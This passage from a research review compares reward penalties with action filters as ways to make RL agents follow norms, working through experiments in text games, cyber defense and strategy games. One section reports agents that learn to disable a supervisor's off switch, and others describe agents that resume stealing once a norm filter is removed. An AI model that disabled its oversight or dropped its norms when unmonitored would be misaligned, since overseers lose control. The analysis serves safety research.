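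Harmful commands gave the agents little advantage in either experiment. The agents earned less than 4% of the remaining points on average, so they rarely reached the parts of a game where a theft leads to points many moves later. Ammanabrolu and colleagues also trained a reversed GALAD, whose command generator preferred the commands that Delphi considered bad. Its harm score was 2.20, but it completed slightly less than the ordinary version (3.49% against 3.76%). If harmful commands don't help the agent score, a modest penalty should be enough to discourage them, and the comparison provides little evidence about cases where they do help.

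The command generator's training data affected the harm score more than the choice between a penalty and a filter did. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained the older agent's generator on a second collection of game transcripts and left its filter unchanged, the harm score rose from 1.48 to 2.16. This increase is more than three times the gap between GALAD's penalty and filter versions.

### Preventing violence and encouraging help

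Al Nahian and colleagues built three small text worlds in which they deliberately made the task conflict with norms. They compared four agents, all of which chose from a list of possible actions. One learned only from the task reward, two learned from the task reward multiplied by a norm score, and the fourth used the norm score to re-rank its actions. This re-ranking filter was present during training. The researchers trained each agent five times in each world.

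The clearest test of violations is Superhero World, where the agent has to stop a bank robbery. It can take a short route, beating an informant and shooting the robbers, or a longer one, doing the informant a favor and persuading the robbers to surrender. All four agents learned to earn the maximum task score, so their violations can be compared at equal performance. The agent with only the task reward favored the violent route, the filtered agent mostly took the peaceful one, and the two agents with altered rewards almost always took it.

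This is the only one of the five comparisons in which changing the reward clearly beat a filter on violations at the same task score. But the norm model was poor. Averaged over three wordings of each action, its scores rated shooting the robbers as more acceptable than unacceptable, and walking north, south, east or west as more unacceptable than acceptable. A poor norm model suits a reward-based design, which can average out mistakes that vary with the wording. A filter with a better classifier might have done just as well.

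Clerk World gave the opposite result, but it measures something else. The agent works in a post office and earns points by finding and stamping forms. Whenever it helps a customer or a coworker, a randomly chosen form becomes worthless. The filtered agent took two to six times as many helpful actions as the others and earned about 40% of the top task score. The agents with altered rewards scored higher but helped almost nobody.

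Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that the filter balances the task against the norm better, but it's hard to tell from these numbers. Helping lowers the score by design, and a designer could reasonably prefer either more help or a higher score. The reward-based agents also had little reason to help, because a multiplied reward is zero whenever the task reward is zero. An additive bonus for each customer helped might have changed their behavior, but the experiment did not include one. And because Clerk World contains no clear violations, we cannot tell from it which design prevents them.

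The experiment's measure of helpful acts is also too broad. In Clerk World and Playground World, an action counts as normative if it is not on the shortest route to finishing the task and does not make the agent fail. This includes looking around and waiting as well as helping a customer.

The norm model rates walking negatively, which makes this worse. The clerk has to walk to find the forms, and the metric counts walking as a task action. Because the filter multiplies each action's score by the norm model's rating, a negative rating for walking can disrupt the agent's movements. If the agent walks less, it will stamp fewer forms and a larger share of its actions will count as "normative", even if it never helps anyone. The published figures don't separate this effect from real helpfulness.

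In Playground World, a child has to collect sports gear, join a team meeting and go out to play. All four agents reached the maximum score. The filtered agent and one of the reward-based agents each had about 40% of their actions counted as normative. Interrupting a teammate during the meeting would also count as normative under this metric, so the tie doesn't show that the two agents were equally well behaved.

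### Filtering during training or afterwards

In MACHIAVELLI, Mujtaba and colleagues compared their filter, which is added after training, with an artificial conscience, a filter present during training. They did not test a penalty there.

The researchers trained a separate agent for 50,000 steps on each of ten games and recorded ten playthroughs per agent. In the table, α is the weight of the norm classifiers in the added filter's choice of actions.

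| Agent | All violations | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 100 | 12.0 |
| Task reward only | 162 | 29.7 |
| Filter present in training | 106 | 27.7 |
| Filter added after training, α = 0.2 | 106 | 19.2 |
| Filter added after training, α = 0.5 | 100 | 15.6 |
| Filter added after training, α = 1 | 95 | 11.9 |
| Both filters, α = 0.2 | 104 | 18.3 |

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasize that the added filter reaches lower violation totals than the conscience without any retraining. It does so at α = 0.5 and above, but the agent loses almost half of its points at α = 0.5 and about 60% at α = 1. It is fairer to compare the rows where both agents committed 106 violations. There, the agent with the conscience kept 89% of the points it had gained over random play, while the agent with the added filter kept 41%.

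This fits the road example, where the filter added after training interrupted a plan the agent already had. Even at α = 0.2, the classifiers choose the action one time in five. The agent's own policy then has an 11% chance of making ten choices in a row, so a plan that depends on a long series of choices will usually be interrupted.

Combining the filters did not help much either. Adding the second filter to the agent with the conscience, at α = 0.2, lowered violations by about 2 and the task score by more than 9 points. Some types of violation fell further. Killings, for example, fell from 102 to 90. But the combination's totals were hardly different from those of the added filter alone.

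Mujtaba and colleagues also ran the added filter in reverse, so that it steered the agent towards violations. At α = 0.2, the reversed filter produced 108 violations and 19.3 points, and the proper filter produced 106 violations and 19.2 points. Both filters cut violations by more than 50 from the original 162, so the drop alone does not show how much the norm classifiers contributed to it.

The most likely explanation is that violations often come with points in these games, so anything that disrupts the agent's pursuit of points moves both the violation count and the score towards those of random play. A useful control would mix in random actions at the same rate without a norm model, but the published comparisons don't include one. At α = 0.8 the direction of the filter made more difference (96 against 110), but it still accounted for only a small part of the fall from 162.

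The classifiers can steer an agent away from the specific violations they target. At α = 0.8, a filter against deception lowered deception to 71, and the reversed version raised it to 159. For killing, the figures were 74 and 144. But most of the drop in total violations seems to come from the agent playing the game less well.

The comparison with the conscience is also complicated by a difference in targets. The conscience penalized immorality, power-seeking and harm to others' well-being all at once, while each added filter targeted a single attribute. The table's totals average over ten such filters, which puts the added filter at a disadvantage on total violations. The added filter has an advantage on individual violations, because the paper compares, for instance, an agent whose filter targeted only killing with one whose conscience penalized all three. The two designs also used different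 classifiers.

The strengths also differ, with the conscience subtracting only 1 or 2 from the Q-value for each kind of harm, compared with 10 in Jiminy Cricket. The paper doesn't state whether the conscience stayed on during the test games. If it did, the experiment compares two active filters, but if it was off, the figure of 106 describes the policy without the filter, and the result would favor filtering during training even more.

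Ten games are also a small sample for such variable results. For the agent trained on points alone, the average killing score was 162, with a standard deviation of 190 across games. The reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant. The paper gives two figures for physical harm at α = 0.5, 85 in one table and 104 in another. These problems are less likely to explain the large difference in points between the two filters.

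### Larger networks

The newest comparison uses computer security instead of stories. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) trained agents to defend a simulated network against an attacker. The task reward starts at zero and falls when the attacker takes over machines or disrupts the main operational server. It also falls by a point when the defender restores a machine, because restoring interrupts service.

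The researchers left database, login and public front-end servers out of the task reward. They made protecting these servers an extra objective, with three versions called confidentiality, integrity and availability. An agent trained only on the task reward never chose the actions that protect these servers. The researchers tried two remedies. The first added a bonus of up to 3 to the training reward whenever the agent took a protective action. The second was a filter added after training, which at full strength selects the action that best protects the chosen servers, regardless of the task policy.

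The researchers measured "alignment" as the share of steps on which the agent chose a protective action. With the largest bonus, average alignment fell from 0.91 on the smallest network (16 machines) to 0.09 on the largest (61 machines). With the full filter, it stayed at 1.00 at every network size. The researchers conclude that reward shaping becomes much less effective as networks grow.

However, the alignment score is biased towards the filter. It counts the actions that the filter prefers, so a full-strength filter scores 1.00 almost by definition, and a half-strength one scores about 0.5. The score doesn't measure whether the servers were safer. The study's "resilience drop" is a better measure of that, as it adds up successful attacks on the three kinds of server. The drop was about 0.6 on every network without a bonus or a filter. The table shows it for two of the three objectives,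 with the largest bonus and the full filter.

| Machines | Alignment, bonus | Alignment, filter | Damage, confidentiality (bonus / filter) | Damage, availability (bonus / filter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.01 / 0.09 |
| 31 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.02 / 0.08 |
| 46 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.08 |
| 61 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.61 / 0.08 |

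For availability, which requires protecting all three kinds of server, the bonus lost its effect on the largest network, where damage was as high as with no bonus. For confidentiality, the bonus lost little of its effect. The agent with the bonus took a protective action on only 6% of its steps on the largest network, yet it kept damage to 0.35, close to the filter's 0.31. A few well-timed actions apparently provided most of the protection. For integrity, neither design reduced overall damage much on any network, partly because the damage measure gives confidentiality 60% of the weight and the integrity agents do not act on the database servers.

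The filter greatly reduced task reward. On the smallest network, the average reward was −588 for the agent trained on the task alone, −841 with the largest bonus and −4,239 with the full filter. An agent that only watched the network got −3,199. The filtered agent spent so much time on the three kinds of server that the rest of the network fared worse than it did under an agent that did nothing. On the largest network, the average was −27,081 with the filter and −3,730 with the bonus.

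Turning the filter on only when needed greatly reduced the loss in task reward. An adaptive version used the task policy alone until the attacker had hit a protected server, then switched to the filter. On the smallest network, this version allowed about the same damage as the full filter, with an average reward of −1,238. It reacts only after the first successful attack, which is acceptable for a server that the agent can restore but not for a norm against killing.

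On small networks, the bonus was the better choice because it protected the servers about as well as the full filter, with far less downside. It also did well against attackers that the agents had not met in training, which headed straight for the protected servers. On the smallest network, the largest bonus kept damage from these attackers to 0.01 or less, compared with 0.12 to 0.16 for the full filter.

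The reason the bonus failed on larger networks is less certain. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus becomes too rare and too diluted for the agent to learn from. The number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673, so a random action was less likely to earn a bonus. But the bonus never exceeded 3 on any network, and a larger one, or more training, might have prevented the collapse. The filter did not have this problem because it involved no learning; the researchers computed its scores from written rules about which actions protect which servers.

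Those rules are the main reason to be cautious about applying the result to norms. A norm model judges actions from text and makes mistakes that a table of servers does not. The study also used a bonus for good actions, whereas a norm penalty punishes bad ones. An agent has to find a protective action before it can earn the bonus, but an agent trained for points will encounter penalties whenever breaking a norm earns points. A penalty might therefore lose less of its effect in a larger environment than this bonus did.

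## What the policy keeps when the norm model is removed

A policy trained under a filter has probably internalized little of the norm and may break it once the norm model is removed, because the filter kept it from trying flagged actions and learning to avoid them. A policy trained with penalties should internalize more, since it had to choose its actions without a filter. Most of the direct evidence comes from games in which the blocked actions are merely useless, so it is an imperfect guide to norms.

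### A test that norm researchers seldom run

To test what a policy keeps, a researcher freezes it so that it stops learning, switches off the norm model and counts violations. Without freezing, the agent would soon learn from thefts that the norm model no longer blocks or penalizes, and the count would reflect that new learning too. The count also needs a baseline from an agent trained on task reward alone. If that agent steals on 90% of its visits to the guardroom, and the filter-trained policy steals on 85% once its filter is off, the policy has kept almost none of the filter's effect.

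The main papers on norm models do not appear to test the policy with the norm model removed. In the Jiminy Cricket experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues averaged their scores over the last 50 episodes of training, with the filter still on. The re-ranking filter of Al Nahian and colleagues also acts at every step. The low violation counts for these filters therefore come from a policy and a norm model working together. In *Balancing Multidimensional Morality and Progression*, a bachelor's thesis that used the same kind of filter, Șerbănescu (2023) writes that "the agent only learns how to progress the game" and that the moral score affects only its choices.

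Agents trained with penalties come closer to showing what a policy keeps without the norm model, because no norm model filters their choices. The penalized agents of Hendrycks and colleagues had lower Immorality scores than the ordinary agent. But they were still in training, so each new violation brought a penalty that could correct the policy.

GALAD doesn't consult Delphi during play, so its scores are also those of an agent whose norm model has been removed. However, what it learned from Delphi is stored in its command generator, a separate network from the one that learns Q-values. Ammanabrolu and colleagues update each Q-value using the highest Q-value among the commands the generator proposes next. A harmful command that the generator leaves out doesn't affect the update, so the Q-network may learn nothing about it. A stricter test would keep the Q-network and replace the generator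 with one that had never learned from Delphi.

In the drone and navigation experiments described earlier, policies trained under a filter often did badly when robotics researchers switched it off, unless training had also penalized the policy whenever the filter corrected it. The arithmetic of a single update shows why.

### One update, with and without a mask

Many policies give each action a number called a logit and choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) illustrates masking with a game that ends after one action and always gives 1 point. The four actions, here called A, B, C and D, all start with a logit of 1, so each has a probability of 25%.

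Suppose the agent picks A. A policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly towards actions that earned reward, multiplies the reward by these amounts:

change to the chosen action's logit = 1 − its probability

change to any other action's logit = −(its probability)

With a reward of 1 and a step size of 1, A's logit rises by 0.75 and the other three fall by 0.25.

Suppose the rules of the game forbid C. An action mask replaces C's logit with a huge negative number, which makes its probability practically zero and raises each of the others to 33%. If the agent picks A again, A's logit rises by 0.67 and those of B and D each fall by 0.33. C's logit doesn't change, because the mask has replaced it with a constant that the agent's actions can't affect. The last two rows of the table follow from these changes.

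| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to logit, no mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Change to logit, C masked | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Next probability, no mask | 47.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Next probability, mask removed after the update | 44.5% | 16.4% | 22.8% | 16.4% |

With the mask off, the forbidden action is now more likely than either of the permitted actions that the agent passed over.

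The ordinary update doesn't teach the agent that C is bad either. When the agent earns a point by picking another action, C's logit falls by 0.25. When it earns a point by picking C, C's logit rises by 0.75. The agent picks C a quarter of the time, so the changes average out to zero. The agent learns to avoid C only if C earns less than the alternatives. If picking C lost the agent a point instead of earning one, C's logit would fall by 0.375 per update on average. A penalty works this way, so it depends on the agent sometimes picking C, which a mask prevents.

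The text-game agents learn Q-values instead of logits, but they have the same gap, because a filtered agent seldom carries out a flagged command.

Huang and Ontañón prove that the updates in masked training use the correct gradient for the masked policy, which is the network combined with the mask. Their proof does not cover how the network behaves without the mask.

They also tried a variant that might fill part of the gap. The agent chooses with the mask on, but the training program calculates the changes as if the mask were off. C's logit then falls by 0.25 each time another action earns a point, and it never gets the compensating rise because the agent never picks C. But C's logit would rise whenever the permitted action went badly, so the variant doesn't reliably teach the policy to avoid C. It scored about as well as ordinary masking or better, but the policy changed much more abruptly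 from one update to the next. On the largest map, the variant needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for ordinary masking. They report no test of this variant with the mask removed.

### Removing the mask in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón ran their main experiment in μRTS, a simplified strategy game. The agent directs a worker, earning 1 point for each resource the worker collects and another for bringing it back to base. At each of up to 200 steps, the agent picks a square on the map, then tells the unit there what to do. Usually only two squares hold a unit it can command, so a random pick is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 by 4 map but only 0.3% of the time on a 24 by 24 map.

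One group of agents trained with a mask that removed invalid units and targets, and was then tested with and without it. Other groups had no mask and lost 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for every invalid action. In the table, a selection is invalid if the agent picked a square with no usable unit or with a unit that wasn't its own. The penalty columns show results for the penalty that scored best on each map, which was always 0.01.

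| Map | Score, mask on | Score, mask removed | Invalid selections per episode, mask removed | Score, best penalty | Invalid selections per episode, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 81 | 40.0 | 0.02 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 137 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 166 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 151 | 0.5 | 0 |

On the largest map, removing the mask cut the score by more than half, and about three-quarters of the agent's selections were invalid. The agent still did far better than chance, making about 50 valid selections per episode, while a random agent would make fewer than one.

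The four-action example may explain the partial success. Suppose training with C masked continues until A's logit is 5 and those of B and D are −1, while C's stays at 1. With the mask off, the agent picks C only 1.8% of the time, because it has learned to prefer A, even though it hasn't learned to avoid C. On a large map there are hundreds of squares like C, and their small probabilities add up, which is probably why removal did more damage there.

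A filter-trained agent could follow a norm in the same indirect way. It would keep taking the long road after the filter is removed, but only while that road is open.

On the three larger maps, by contrast, the penalized agents mostly avoided invalid selections but gathered almost nothing. The 1-point penalty gave the worst results, which Huang and Ontañón attribute to discouraged exploration. On the 24 by 24 map, agents trained with that penalty still made about 50 invalid selections per episode and scored zero.

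The smallest map is the best case for penalties. There the agent trained with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40, as high as the masked agent, and made almost no invalid selections, though it never had a mask. The masked agent made 81 invalid selections once its mask was removed. A small penalty can therefore teach both the task and the restriction when the task is easy enough to explore, and the policy keeps both. With a penalty of 1 on the same map, the agent scored nothing.

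Each result is an average over only four training runs. The mask also didn't stop agents from giving a valid unit an impossible order. But the gap between 81 invalid selections and 0.02 is too large for either limitation to matter much.

### Masked agents in Craftax

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, repeated the removal test in Craftax, a much richer survival game, and found a much larger effect. Craftax has nine floors and 43 actions, of which only five to eight are usually valid. For example, "Descend" works only on a ladder and after the player has killed eight monsters on that floor. An invalid action does nothing and carries no penalty.

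The researchers trained some agents with the true mask and others with no mask. A third group trained with the true mask and also learned to predict it. The network in this group had an extra output for each action, which estimated whether the action was valid at that moment, and training added the errors of these estimates to the usual objective:

total loss = loss on the task + λ × loss on validity predictions

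At test time, the predictions can replace the true mask by blocking every action whose estimated chance of being valid is below 50%. These are the scores for the largest of three network designs.

| Training | Score with the true mask | Score with a predicted mask |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and validity prediction, standard weighting | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and validity prediction, weighted by effect on the policy | 48.8 | 43.2 |

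The −0.9 result comes from a test with a predicted mask, but according to the appendix, these agents had no output for predicting one. The paper does not state what produced the mask instead. If an untrained predictor blocked actions arbitrarily, the agents may have been unable to make useful moves, which would be worse than having no mask. The fall from 45.6 to −0.9 therefore does not prove that a masked policy is helpless by itself.

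The Craftax score was −0.9 for all three network designs, with no visible variation between runs. Craftax subtracts 0.1 for each point of health lost, so an agent scores −0.9 by losing nine points of health and achieving nothing. An agent with no mask would waste many turns, but some of its actions should still have worked, as they did in μRTS. This also makes the collapse weaker evidence about the policy than it seems.

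A measurement in the same appendix avoids the problem by using the probability that the policy gave to "descend" before the mask took effect. Where descending was invalid, the masked agents still gave it a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5. They had learned that descending is useful on a ladder, and the network applied this everywhere else too. Because the mask blocked every useless attempt, the agents never had the experience that would have corrected it.

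An agent that has earned points by taking keys from hooks and drawers will probably also give "take key" a high value beside a sleeping guard. The norm filter blocks the theft each time, so the value stays high, and the agent could easily take the key as soon as the filter is removed.

A designer can also use this method to measure what a filtered policy would do without its filter. It's enough to put the policy in a situation where it could gain by stealing and record its action probabilities before the filter acts, so the test doesn't require an actual theft.

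The 43.2 also does not show how the policy behaves unfiltered, because those agents ran without the true mask but their own predictions still blocked actions. Applied to norms, this means the agent carries a small copy of the norm model inside its own network, which is useful if the original takes too much compute to run or is unavailable after training. The agent has not internalized the norm in the strict sense, because a filter still blocks actions. The appendix does show that the policy itself improved somewhat, as agents with validity prediction gave "descend" a lower probability where it was invalid.

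Predicting validity also changed how the network represented the game. In agents trained only with the mask, internal representations of situations where an action was valid had a correlation of about 0.8 with those of situations where it was invalid. Predicting validity lowered this to about 0.4, which matters because a network has trouble treating two kinds of situation differently if it represents them almost identically.

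The weighting of mistakes made a large difference, 43.2 against 21.2. The better scheme gives most weight to the mistakes that would change the policy most. Misjudging an action the agent favors can ruin its play, but an error about one it would never choose has no effect. A norm predictor would probably also benefit from training that focuses mostly on the violations the agent is inclined to commit.

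If the true mask won't be available later, though, the obvious comparison is with the agents that never had one. They scored 43.9, slightly more than 43.2. Their score is the same in both columns, presumably because their tests used no mask. In this game, these agents learned which actions to avoid just by trying useless ones and gaining nothing from them.

### Learning to avoid an action too widely

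Learning that lesson slowed the training of unmasked agents. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the delay to what they call valid action suppression, in which an agent learns to avoid an action where it is useless and then also avoids it where it is needed.

Their example is a corridor with a staircase at the far end. The agent has to walk right to the stairs, then descend. Descending does nothing in the corridor, so each update there slightly lowers the logit of "descend". But the network uses many of the same parameters for the corridor and the staircase, so the logit also falls at the staircase before the agent has ever been there. When the agent arrives, it almost never tries to descend.

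They prove a limit on how likely the action can still be when the agent first arrives:

probability of the action ≤ exp(−K) / n

Here n is the number of actions, and K is the sum of the earlier reductions to the action's logit in that situation. Each reduction is larger when the action compares badly with the alternatives and when the network represents the new situation similarly to familiar ones. The proof assumes a simplified network in which that representation stays fixed.

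With 43 actions, the starting probability is 2.3%, and a K of 5.5 is enough to push it below 0.01%. In Craftax, the probability of "descend" in places where it was valid fell below 0.01% within 50 million steps. It stayed under 1% for more than 100 million of the billion steps, and recovered only after the agent had reached ladders often enough to learn what they were for.

One standard remedy is to give the agent a small reward for keeping its choices varied. This guarantees each choice a minimum probability, but that minimum can be extremely small. With a maximum reward of 1 and the settings the researchers used for their two smaller networks, it is exp(−10,000).

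A norm penalty could cause the same trouble, and perhaps more of it. The useless actions in Craftax only waste a turn, while a penalty makes a flagged action compare much worse with the alternatives, which makes each reduction larger. Norms with rare but important exceptions would be most at risk. An agent that has lost points for every window it broke may not break one to get a child out of a burning house. Tennant and colleagues saw something similar when they trained language models with a penalty for one kind of defection and the models came to cooperate almost everywhere.

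This overreach and one of the claimed advantages of penalties have the same source, which is generalization through shared parameters. An agent that loses points for stealing keys can learn to leave purses alone too, but nothing in the training process limits how far this generalization extends.

The removal test should measure how often the frozen policy breaks the norm where it applies and how often it avoids the same action where that action is acceptable. If the norm forbids taking keys without permission, a policy that never takes any key would commit no violations but would also leave permitted keys behind. A policy trained with a filter is free to take permitted keys once the filter is removed, so training with penalties could lead to fewer violations but more unnecessary avoidance.

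### How learning algorithms treat blocked actions

The mask discussed so far removes actions before the agent chooses. Often a filter or a human supervisor instead lets the agent choose, then replaces the choice. What the policy learns from these replacements depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms, which differ in how they value the situation that an action leads to.

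| Algorithm | How it values the next situation | Disabled the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best action there, even if a supervisor would replace it | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | By the action the policy would choose there | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the action the agent actually carries out there | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Doesn't value situations; tries whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward | Yes |

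The last column comes from one of their experiments, in which an agent has to walk through a small grid to a goal. At one square on the way, a supervisor may stop the agent for the rest of the episode, unless it has first detoured to press a button that disables the off switch. Agents using Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa walked straight towards the goal and left the off switch enabled. Agents using Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies went to the button first.

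Virtual Sarsa, like Q-learning, ignores the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later interruptions but not for any replacement of the action it is choosing now. Evolution strategies account for both, because they judge a policy only by its total reward at the end.

Agents trained with these algorithms don't learn to respect the norm. In the road example, suppose a filter replaces nine thefts in ten with turning back. Agents using Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa still take the shortcut. An agent using Empirical Sarsa learns that the room is worth only 2.8 points on average, so it takes the road. But if it starts in the room, it attempts the theft, much like the agent with a moderate penalty. Evolution strategies would also favor the road, and in training runs that start in the room they would favor attempting the theft, because an attempt earns 2.8 points on average and turning back earns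 2. Once the filter is off, all these agents steal when they are beside the guard.

If the filter never lets a forbidden action through, the outcome is less predictable. The convergence proofs for the first three algorithms require the agent to take every action in every situation repeatedly, which a strict ban prevents. The agent's estimate of the theft's value then stays at its initial guess or changes as the network learns from similar actions.

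Langlois and Everitt see advantages in an algorithm that ignores interventions. An agent trained with it has no reason to disable an off switch. They also describe a self-driving car whose supervisor keeps it on the road during training but won't be there later. The car shouldn't learn to rely on the supervisor, and training it with Q-learning avoids this.

Ignoring the supervisor works for the car as long as its reward already counts leaving the road as a failure. But an agent that ignores the supervisor learns only from the task reward, which favors stealing in the guardroom, so the property that protects the off switch also lets the agent learn to steal.

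In a separate experiment, Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method. It behaved differently from the other four methods, and they left the explanation to later work. Both masking studies used a policy gradient method, so the results for Q-learning and Sarsa may not carry over to those studies.

### Invalid actions never pay

The masking studies concern actions that gain the agent nothing. For example, ordering an empty square to gather wood wastes a turn. Breaking a norm, however, often brings a reward, and this changes what the agent can learn from each kind of training.

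The task reward itself discourages invalid actions. The unmasked Craftax agents learned to avoid useless actions without a penalty because every useless action was worse than some valid alternative. The suppression proof also depends on this condition. When theft increases the task reward, unfiltered training teaches the agent to steal instead. The unmasked agents' figure of 43.9 therefore has no counterpart for norms unless the designer adds a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from violating them.

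The task score also becomes a misleading measure of what the policy has kept. Removing a norm filter may raise the score, because the agent can now take the treasure, and a developer who watched only the score might mistake this for an improvement. The damage from removing a validity mask is obvious because the score falls.

In one respect, penalties should work better for norms than for invalid actions, because norm violations are a much smaller share of what an agent can do. In μRTS on the largest map, 99.7% of random selections were invalid, so a penalized agent lost points for nearly everything it tried. In Jiminy Cricket, the penalized agents completed as much of the games as the ordinary ones. The failure of penalties on large maps is therefore weak evidence about norm penalties, although an agent whose classifier flags a great many harmless actions could have similar trouble.

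How much a removal test reveals depends on whether violations help the agent in the chosen game. Șerbănescu trained her agents on the Jiminy Cricket game *Suspect*, where the player has to solve a murder. Nearly every immoral act, such as destroying evidence, sets the player back or loses the game. Her agent with an overwhelming weight on morality took no immoral actions and reached 1.81% completion, compared with 1.34% for an agent with a modest weight, but she ran so few trials that the difference may be luck. In such a game, an agent could eventually learn the norm from the task reward alone, and removing the filter might then do little harm.

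An agent may take a long time to learn that violations can earn reward. On *Suspect*, the ordinary agent of Hendrycks and colleagues had an Immorality of 5.62 after training, the same as an agent with random Q-values. Across all 25 games, the trained agent averaged 3.13 and the random one 2.75. Random play would therefore produce most of the harm the trained agent did, and the trained agent had hardly begun to learn this. The expert solutions average 14.12, even though their writers avoided most unnecessary harm, so an agent that got much further in the games would have far more chances to gain reward through violations.

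A removal test on current Jiminy Cricket agents would be too easy, since they have learned little wrongdoing for the filter to block. MACHIAVELLI would be a harder test because agents trained there only for points committed 62% more violations than agents playing at random. A policy that stayed near the random level with its filter off would therefore have learned some restraint.

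## Changing the norms after the agent has been trained

If designers add a prohibition after training, a filter enforces it from the agent's next choice, while an agent trained with a penalty follows the old norms until someone retrains it. Further training on task reward alone can also erode the norms an agent learned from a penalty, but a filter keeps enforcing its norms as long as it stays on.

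### Replacing the norm model

In the road example (7 points for the road, 10 for stealing the key, 2 for turning back), the old norms forbid only the theft. Suppose the designer installs a new norm model without retraining the agent. The new norms might allow the agent to take the key, or they might still forbid this and also forbid the road, perhaps because it crosses a burial ground.

| Arrangement | New norms allow taking the key | New norms also forbid the road |
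|---|---|---|
| Filter added after training | Shortcut, takes the key: 10 points | Shortcut, turns back: 2 points |
| Filter present in training | Road: 7 points | Shortcut, turns back: 2 points |
| Penalty of 9 | Road: 7 points | Road: 7 points, breaking the new norm every game |

The agent with the filter added after training adapts best. It has learned how many points every option is worth, so it takes the key as soon as the filter allows it.

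The agent that trained with a filter obeys the new ban at once but doesn't use the new permission, because its estimate that the shortcut leads to only 2 points still reflects the old norms. If it chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their Q-values, it enters the room about once in 150 games. If its estimate for taking the key is still at a starting value of 0, it takes the key on about one visit in eight, or once in 1,250 games. The designer can help it learn to use the permission sooner by training it further with the new filter on and making it explore more.

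The penalized agent doesn't respond to the new norm model, because it no longer consults one. It will cross the burial ground in every game until the designer retrains it with a penalty for doing so.

Retraining can work, but the designer has to repeat it every time the norms change. Tennant and colleagues, for example, retrained language models to partly unlearn a selfish strategy. In their cyber-defense experiments, Mujtaba and colleagues trained separate agents for each of three security priorities, and each agent took 500,000 steps to train on the smallest network. With the filter, one set of agents served all three priorities, and an operator could change the filter's weight during an attack.

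A priority learned in training can also hurt performance when conditions change. When facing an attacker that ignored the servers covered by the availability bonus, agents trained with the largest bonus earned less task reward than agents trained with none.

### A conscience and a reversed filter

Mujtaba and colleagues replaced agents' norms with their opposites in MACHIAVELLI. They took agents trained with an artificial conscience and added a reversed version of their filter, which favors one kind of violation at a time and has a weight α of 0.8. The table compares these agents with agents trained for points alone, on a scale where random play scores 100.

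| Violation | Conscience | Conscience, reversed filter | Points only | Points only, reversed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 98 | 162 | 142 | 159 |
| Killing | 102 | 163 | 162 | 144 |
| Intended harm | 114 | 164 | 172 | 156 |
| Stealing | 105 | 137 | 134 | 137 |
| Trespassing | 102 | 116 | 197 | 121 |
| Unfairness | 121 | 108 | 172 | 102 |

Deception, killing and intended harm rose close to or above the points-only agent's levels, and stealing reached the points-only level too. Trespassing rose relatively little, and unfairness fell, although Mujtaba and colleagues describe all three of stealing, trespassing and unfairness as having relatively small increases. The unfairness classifier was only 67% accurate, so it could hardly steer the agent towards unfair choices.

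With the reversed filter on, the two kinds of agent had similar results, though the conscience-trained agents killed more. This is weak evidence that the conscience had no lasting effect, because at α = 0.8 the classifiers choose four actions in five. An agent that would never kill by its own choice would still kill whenever the classifiers chose a killing for it, so this test would give similar results whether or not the agent had internalized the norm.

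With a weaker filter, the agent's own policy has more influence on its actions. At α = 0.2, the conscience-trained agents killed less than the points-only agents (102 against 117) and trespassed less (104 against 113), but they deceived slightly more (116 against 111) and intended slightly more harm (127 against 122). With only ten games and such variable scores, these differences could easily be noise.

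The reversed filter also didn't make the conscience-trained agent behave like the points-only agent. The conscience-trained agent's score fell from 27.7 points to 14.6, whereas the points-only agent earned 29.7. It committed violations because the classifiers selected them, even though they often lowered its score.

The experiment therefore shows that a strong filter can override earlier training, which is useful to know if the earlier norms were wrong. To measure how long the earlier training persists, researchers could switch off both filters, keep training the conscience-trained agents for points, and count the steps until they violate norms as often as the points-only agents.

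### Further learning from task reward alone

An agent that keeps learning from points with its filter on is in the same position as before. If the filter was added after training, this extra learning may even help. The agent can discover that the room now yields only 2 points and switch to the road, provided its learning rule accounts for the actions it actually carries out. But its estimate of the shortcut then depends on the current norms and will be out of date if they change.

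An agent trained with a penalty fares worse, because the new training no longer includes the penalty. Suppose it starts with values of 7 for the road, 2 for the shortcut, 2 for turning back and 1 for stealing. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value and learns with a step size of 0.5, as in the earlier Q-learning example.

| Theft | Average wait since the last one | Value of stealing afterwards | Value of the shortcut afterwards |
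|---|---|---|---|
| First | 560 games | 5.5 | 2 |
| Second | 150 games | 7.75 | 3.75 |
| Third | 27 games | 8.9 | 5.75 |
| Fourth | 4 or 5 games | 9.4 | 7.3 |

After the fourth theft, the agent preferred the shortcut to the road. It had mostly followed the norm for hundreds of games, then unlearned it over the last thirty or so. A designer who checked after 300 games would more likely than not have seen no thefts. An agent that always chose the action with the highest estimated value would never have found out that stealing had become worthwhile again, so how long a norm lasts depends partly on how much the agent explores.

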